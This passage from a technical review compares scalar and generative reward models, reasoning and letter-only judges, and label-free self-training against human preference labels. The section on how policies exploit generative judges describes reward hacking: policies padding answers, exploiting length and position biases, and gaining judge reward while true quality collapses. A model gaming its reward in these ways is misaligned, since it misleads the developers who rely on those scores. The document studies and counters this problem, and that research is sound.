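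Gold relabelled about 21,800 more pairs to train smaller Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Half of these judges were trained by supervised fine-tuning to give a letter, and the other half by GRPO to reason first. The reasoning judges agreed with Gold more often at every size. At 4 billion parameters, a reasoning judge's agreement with Gold was 60.0% before training, 64.7% after it was trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning, and 83.2% after GRPO.

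Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters by online DPO. The policy writes two stories for each prompt, the judge compares them in both orders, and the DPO loss makes the preferred story more likely. If the two verdicts conflict, the trainer discards the pair. Every ten steps, the researchers saved a set of the policy's stories, and Gold compared the sets to give each an Elo rating. A lead of 100 Elo corresponds to an expected win rate of 64%.

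Policies trained with the more accurate judges were usually worse. The table shows how much higher the policy's best rating was with a letter-only judge than with a reasoning judge of the same size.

| Policy | Judge | Lead of the letter-only judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
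| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The letter-only judge did better in seven of the eight settings, and by 126 Elo on average. Five of the intervals exclude zero, but each policy was trained only once, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

Even among versions of the same judge, higher accuracy did not always lead to a better policy. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points during GRPO and trained a policy with each version. The version saved after 250 steps produced a better policy than the one saved after 300 steps, although it agreed with Gold less often (79.2% versus 82.3% of the time).

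Increasing model size helped more consistently. Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula in which a policy's Elo rating rises by a fixed amount each time the policy or the judge doubles in size. With letter-only judges, doubling the policy's size added about 176 Elo and doubling the judge's added about 136. With reasoning judges, the gains were 119 and 116. The formula fits closely, but it has six parameters fitted to only 16 policies, so it is less reliable for predicting new experiments.

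Judges larger than the policy were still useful. When letter-only judges were used to train a 4-billion-parameter policy, the average of its five best ratings rose from 1,467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1,513 with an 8-billion-parameter one and 1,630 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Reasoning judges showed a less steady gain with size, and the average was higher with the 8-billion-parameter judge (1,488) than with the 14-billion-parameter one (1,437).

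### Can the reversal be trusted?

A judge's accuracy on a fixed test may not carry over to the answers that the policy writes later in training, so Meta's researchers trained the RLLM judge on the policy's own answers. Raychev and colleagues trained all their judges on stories by people and then used them on stories by language models. This change may have hurt the reasoning judges more than the others.

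The effect of a judge's errors also depends on which pairs it gets wrong. In DPO, a reversed label changes the update more for some pairs of answers than for others, so two judges that are each wrong on 20% of pairs can push a policy in quite different directions. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but didn't measure it.

There are other reasons not to attribute the result to the reasoning itself. The two sets of judges differ in training method as well as output, with one trained by supervised fine-tuning and the other by GRPO. Gold is a letter-only Qwen3 model, so it may share biases with the letter-only judges that don't come from the Reddit votes. When Raychev and colleagues had a different, much larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from the best policies, it chose the letter-only judge's policy 42 times, barely more than half.

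A high rating from Gold also doesn't mean that people would enjoy the stories. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94% of the stories from the letter-only judge's best policy began with the same line. A person who read three of the stories would notice this repetition across prompts, but a judge can't detect it when it only compares two answers to the same prompt.

### How policies exploit generative judges

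Reward hacking is a problem for generative reward models too. In one of Raychev and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge peaked at 803 Elo around step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460, while its rating from its own judge kept rising. It ended below the 542 Elo reached by a policy whose judge was the same Qwen3 model without any judge training. Lai and colleagues saw the same pattern with the Reward Reasoning Model.

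Policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 Elo between their best and final ratings, compared with 60 for letter-only judges. Larger policies also peaked sooner. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, while the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130. The larger policy may have learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses faster, though the ratings alone can't confirm that. A developer who stops training at the right time loses little, but identifying that time requires a judge that isn't used to train the policy.

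Reflection had the same problem when training Beam. In its first attempt, the policy's rating peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the generative reward model. The second attempt, with stronger judges and better reference answers, stopped improving early. The third kept improving throughout, after Reflection closed off several ways of gaming the reward.

Some of these were familiar chatbot habits. The reward model preferred longer answers, so Reflection subtracted a penalty for length. It also added two graders, one to catch padding, such as unnecessary follow-up questions, and one to catch answers that withheld something, for example by asking for clarification instead of answering. Reflection used human labels to measure how often each grader was right, and set the size of its penalties accordingly.

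Reflection also compared ways of turning judgements into rewards, and its results support Wang, Zhu and colleagues' account of verdict probabilities. Rewards based on the model's raw preference for one letter saturated, so answers that were only marginally better, or no better, got nearly the highest reward. Scoring each answer separately compressed the scores for a whole group into about a quarter of the available range. Five-level pairwise verdicts worked best, and Reflection adopted them.

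GRPO's normalization would widen a narrow range of scores, so a narrow range alone shouldn't do much harm. But it would also amplify any noise in the scores and give more weight to a length penalty of fixed size.

If the reference answer is too weak, every rollout beats it easily and the group provides little signal. Reflection found that references from mid-sized models were strong enough at first but too weak by the end of training.

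Beam is one of the few cases in which people judged the trained policy. Reflection collected new human judgements every two weeks on answers from the latest version. Early on, people's overall preferences depended most on whether an answer covered everything in the request, but as the policy improved, they depended more on whether it stayed focused. Reflection used these judgements to keep its automatic evaluation in line with human preferences. That evaluation predicted that Beam would beat GLM 5.2, another open-weight model, in 56.5% of comparisons, and human raters preferred Beam in 56.3%. The result shows that a generative reward model can help train a policy that people like, but Reflection reports no policy trained with a scalar model for comparison.

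### An experiment that could settle the dispute

None of these experiments gives both kinds of reward model the same labels and computation, then has people judge the resulting policies. A decisive experiment could use a single base model and a human-labelled dataset such as HelpSteer3 to train a scalar model, a generative model that gives only a letter, and a generative model that writes a critique. None of them would see the annotators' explanations. Including the letter-only model would separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of judging in text.

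Researchers should run the comparison once with equal labels and base models, and again with equal computation. Equalizing computation could change the result, because NVIDIA needed about 100 times as much machine time to train a generative model on HelpSteer3 as to train a scalar one. With the same computation, a scalar model could have a much larger base, and Raychev and colleagues' results suggest that a larger judge can train a better policy, at least among generative judges. The total should also include the computation used to judge every rollout during policy training.

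Each reward model would need to supply rewards in its usual form and as win counts, so that the scalar model also benefits from ranking. Training several policies with each reward model would show how much results vary between training runs. The researchers would have to fix the stopping rule in advance and report the final policies as well as the best ones, because results with reasoning judges can be good at their peak and poor later.

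People who hadn't labelled the training data would then compare the policies' answers without knowing which reward model had trained each policy. About 2,200 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting a 53% to 47% preference. At a dollar per comparison, testing each pair of policies would cost about $2,200, which is small compared with the cost of training a generative reward model on HelpSteer3.

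## How much human labels add to what the model already knows

In some tests, including those of ConsistRM by Liang and colleagues, judges trained on their own votes have done about as well as judges trained on human labels. Either the training taught the model something new about what people prefer, or the model had already learned most of it and the training only made its verdicts more consistent. The difference matters most to developers whose users want something unusual, because more consistent verdicts about common preferences won't help those users.

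### Consistency and correction

If each verdict on a pair has a 70% chance of being right, a majority of seven votes is right whenever at least four of them are:

P(majority right) = the sum over *k* = 4 to 7 of C(7, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(7−*k*) = 87%,

where C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* votes out of seven. If each verdict has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 29% of the time. Voting removes errors that vary from sample to sample and entrenches errors that the model makes most of the time.

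Most datasets contain both kinds of pair. If a model has a 70% chance of giving the right verdict on 800 pairs and a 40% chance on another 200, a single verdict per pair will be right on about 640 of the 1,000, and a majority vote of seven on about 757. If training continues until the model always gives its majority verdict, it will be right on 800. Its accuracy will have risen from 64% to 80%, although it still favours the same answer on every pair as it did at the start. On the 200 difficult pairs, its accuracy will have fallen from 40% to zero.

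Higher single-verdict accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned new preferences. A better baseline is the starting model's majority vote, which shows how accurate the model can become through consistency alone. When Wilson and colleagues made that comparison in mathematics, training on majority-vote labels produced most of the gain in single-answer accuracy that training on true labels did, but only about a quarter of the gain in majority-vote accuracy.

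In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect of training on majority votes. With a KL penalty of strength β, fully training on one majority label multiplies the odds of the majority answer by *e*^(1/β). If β were 1, a 60% probability would become 80%. Repeated training moves the probability towards 100%, provided the majority answer stays the same. The outputs that reach that answer keep their relative probabilities, so a judge that changed in this way would write the same critiques as before, except those that led to the other verdict.

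The proof treats each question separately. To test the idea, He, Zuo and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward based on confidence instead of votes. On 22 problems, training only made the model more confident in its original answer, whether right or wrong. On two others, its answer changed from wrong to right, and on the last, from right to wrong.

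Training on one problem can also change the model's answer to another. The researchers trained the model on six problems for which the reward mostly favoured wrong solutions, again one at a time. Its answers to two unseen problems changed from wrong to right. But these were the same two problems it had corrected when trained on them directly, so they may have been unusually easy to correct.

### Gains followed by collapse

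He, Zuo and colleagues also trained the same model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 mathematics problems with majority-vote rewards. At first it matched or beat a copy trained on the true answers, but then its accuracy fell while its majority-vote reward kept rising. The researchers varied the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts, and tried four rewards based on confidence. The model eventually got worse under nearly every setting. The most stable setting lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

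Collapse depended on the number of training problems and the starting model. Over 600 steps, training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 without instruction tuning, while the instruction-tuned version lasted longer.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for the effect of dataset size. All questions update the same weights, so a tendency that affects every answer receives a push from every question. Ding's model has two possible answers per question. If the first has probability *p* and the policy samples three answers, the average push towards the first is

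*F* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1).

Suppose *p* is 0.6 on half the questions and 0.4 on the rest. The pushes are +0.048 and −0.048, which cancel out in the shared weights. If a random fluctuation then raises every *p* by 0.02, the pushes become +0.057 and −0.039. The net push of 0.018 is towards the first answer on every question, so the fluctuation grows. With starting probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the same fluctuation produces a net push of 0.018 in the opposite direction, so it shrinks. Fluctuations change from growing to shrinking at a confidence of about 79%.

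With more questions, each one gets a smaller share of the training, so the model takes longer to reach that confidence on it, while the shared tendency grows at the same rate. Above some number of questions, the tendency dominates and the model collapses, giving the same answer to everything. In a small Transformer, the kind of network behind language models, Ding prevented collapse by removing the shared tendency and caused it by putting the tendency back. The theory's predictions of which runs would collapse were poorly calibrated.

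These experiments used mathematics problems or simplified tasks, and He, Zuo and colleagues exclude general self-rewarding methods from their analysis. Applying the results to preferences is therefore an inference, though Ding's two answers closely resemble a judge's choice between A and B. For a judge, the shared tendency could be position bias. A judge that always chooses A votes unanimously in each order, so it earns full reward if the votes for each order are counted separately. Pooling the votes from both orders would produce a tie and remove the reward. Pooling wouldn't remove a bias towards longer answers, because the same answer is longer in both orders.

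Preference datasets usually contain far more than 512 pairs, which should make collapse more likely, although starting from an instruction-tuned model, as judges usually do, should delay it. A developer needs some human-labelled test pairs to notice when accuracy starts to fall, because the model's agreement with its own votes will keep rising.

### Combining a few labels with many votes

In 2024, He, Wang and colleagues tested a method for training reward models on partly labelled data. They trained each model on a fraction of their 700,000 labelled pairs, then had it judge the rest with the labels hidden. They kept the judgments to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.8, retrained it on these pseudo-labels and the original labels, and repeated the process. The models output only a letter, with no critique.

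Llama-3-8B scored 68.8% on RewardBench after training on 43,750 labels, and three rounds of self-training raised its score to 84.2%. Training on all 700,000 labels gave 86.2%, so self-training closed 88% of the gap. However, the starting score was unusually low. Mahan and colleagues' letter-only model, built from a slightly newer Llama, scored 78.9% after training on 61,000 pairs. He, Wang and colleagues also found that starting with a quarter of the labels left Llama little room to improve, which suggests that most of the labels added very little.

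The voting arithmetic doesn't explain their experiment with PairRM, a small existing reward model. Self-training without new human labels raised its accuracy on safety questions from 40%, which is below chance, to 89%, but lowered its accuracy on hard chat questions from 53% to 43%. The pseudo-labels came from a separate collection of pairs, so training on them may have shifted a general tendency, such as how much the model favours refusals. Label-free training can therefore change a model's preferences, but the method doesn't ensure that they improve.

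In mathematics, *TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses labelled questions to decide which of the model's majority answers to train on. It tracks the share of solutions to each question that match the label or, if there is no label, the majority answer. An unlabelled question is added to the training if its share changes over time much as the average for labelled questions does. With 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 45.6% on six tests, compared with 45.5% with 45,000 labelled questions. But training on the 4,000 labelled questions alone gave 43.1%, so the 41,000 extra labels that TraPO did without added only 2.4 points.

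Training on 1,000 labelled questions still gave a higher score (39.4%) than the best label-free method reached with 45,000 questions (38.3%). Adding 3,000 questions with voted labels to the 1,000 labelled ones didn't help, giving 39.2%. Using TraPO to filter the voted labels raised the score to 42.6%.

Several of the same researchers have since tried to use more of the unlabelled data. In *GeoMin*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate that TraPO uses only about 12% of the unlabelled questions with reliable votes. Their method compares the model's internal representations of new solutions with those of known right and wrong ones, and they report that it beats full supervision with 10% of the labels. In *DE-Venus*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combine these methods in one software framework and report a gain of up to 14 points on a business task with 500 labels.

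### Choosing which labels to buy

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) select questions for labelling during training. Their method, CARE, uses small classifiers to predict which votes are right. It trains on the votes rated most likely to be right, obtains labels for the doubtful questions where a correction should matter most, and drops the rest.

With labels for 20% of the questions, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 43.6% on mathematics, compared with 44.6% with every label and 36.5% with none. Labelling a random 20% and using votes for the rest gave 35.5%, slightly worse than no labels. The wrong votes lowered the score, since training on only the randomly chosen labelled questions worked better than adding the voted ones.

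| Method | Task | Labels | Same number of labels, simpler training | With the method | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training, Llama-3-8B | Judging preferences | 43,750 | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |
| Self-training, Gemma-2B | Judging preferences | 175,000 | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| TraPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | 4,000 | 43.1% | 45.6% | 45.5% |
| CARE, Qwen3-8B-Base | Mathematics | 20% of questions | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

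Of the methods in the table, only self-training has results on reward models.

CARE would need to change to work with preference labels. Wang, Lu and colleagues measure the value of a label by the distance between two lists of advantages, one from the vote and the other from the true answer. In the problem about Tim's cable package, where $42 won the vote with two of eight solutions and one solution gave the correct $34, that distance is 4.4. It would have been 2.8 if no solution had been correct.

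A wrong vote between A and B reverses the sign of every advantage, so the distance is 2√8, or about 5.7, however the eight verdicts split. Correcting any wrong vote is therefore worth the same by this measure, and the developer only needs to predict which votes are wrong. The exception is when all eight verdicts agree. GRPO then learns nothing from the pair, even with a human label, and these pairs include the ones on which the model is most firmly wrong.

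### Returns from more human labels

The clearest measurements of how accuracy grows with human labels are old. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Doubling the number of labels raised accuracy by about 1.1 points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives a formula for judging helpfulness:

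accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(*P* / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(*D* / 80,000),

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the size of the labelled dataset. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the labels adds about one point, close to the earlier estimate. The fit was rough, and results on other preference data were less regular.

On a logarithmic curve, returns diminish from the start. At a dollar per label, going from 8,000 labels to 16,000 costs $8,000 and adds 1.1 points, while going from 32,000 to 64,000 costs $32,000 and adds the same amount. The curve must also flatten as it approaches the limit set by annotator disagreement. In the summary experiments, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was already approaching the accuracy of a single person.

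With newer starting models, gains may level off after fewer labels. In the mathematics runs that Yang, Zhu and colleagues used as baselines for TraPO, each doubling of the labels added about 1.9 points between 1,000 and 4,000 labels, but only 0.7 between 4,000 and 45,000. For preferences, GRAM did well with only 3,000 summary labels and MSRL with 5,000 image and video pairs in its last step, but both had already learned from many other labelled pairs.

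*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) covers a wider range, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, but a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences. The experiments also keep 300 comparisons per prompt, so what they vary is the number of prompts, from two to 1,000. For both reasons, the results are a poor guide to how many human labels a developer should buy.

### Preferences from earlier training

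Training "without human labels" usually starts from a chat model that its developers had already tuned on human preferences, so the phrase describes only the last stage of training. When J1 learns from constructed pairs, or ConsistRM from its own votes, some of its success may come from those earlier human labels.

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) looked for such inherited preferences in models' internal representations. On standard preference datasets, chosen and rejected answers formed overlapping clusters with different centres, and the distance between the centres grew by up to 40% after instruction and preference tuning. On PRISM, which records the preferences of people from many cultures, the distance shrank or disappeared after tuning. This suggests that tuning on common preferences can make a model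 worse at recognising less common ones, though the distance doesn't directly measure how well the model judges.

In a more direct comparison, they had five models with up to 14 billion parameters label HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. All five scored between 47% and 51%, no better than guessing. The largest scored 71.2% on UltraFeedback, where the labels come from GPT-4. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a model's internal values, reached 57–62% on HH-RLHF after training on 500 human labels. Two annotators agree on only about 63% of HH-RLHF pairs.

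So 500 human labels added around ten points where the models' own verdicts added nothing. But stronger AI labellers do better. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the reward model trained on AI labels scored well above chance on helpful dialogue, though human labels still added eight points.

The probe also worked about as well on models that had received only pretraining. To rule out memorised labels, Galatolo and Beloucif tested Llama 2 on a dataset released four months after the model, and the probe was 78% accurate. Earlier preference tuning therefore can't account for all the information about preferences in these models. Much of it seems to come from ordinary text, and a small number of labels can then identify which differences between answers matter to a particular group.

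### Preferences that the starting model gets wrong

A good test would use preferences that the starting model consistently gets wrong. Suppose a company makes software for stage managers, most of whom prefer the blunt reply to the panicking user. If the model votes for the warm reply all eight times, training on its own votes can't correct it, and neither can GRPO with a human label. Supervised fine-tuning still could, because its loss raises the probability of the labelled verdict even when the model never samples it.

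Researchers could collect pairs on which a large majority of such a group disagrees with the model's vote, pooled over both orders. A second set of people from the group should then relabel those pairs, because selecting for disagreement also selects for annotation mistakes. The researchers would train on half the pairs and test on the other half.

The researchers would train some copies of the model on its own votes and others on increasing numbers of human labels, using both supervised fine-tuning and GRPO. If voting only makes the model more consistent, the copies trained on votes should do even worse on the test pairs than the starting model. If they do better, label-free training has taught them something about this group. The copies trained on human labels would show how many labels it takes to reverse a preference.

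Repeating the experiment with a pretrained model that has had no preference tuning would measure how much earlier labels contributed. The researchers would first have to teach that model the judging format, using examples with random verdicts so that the examples don't also teach it preferences.
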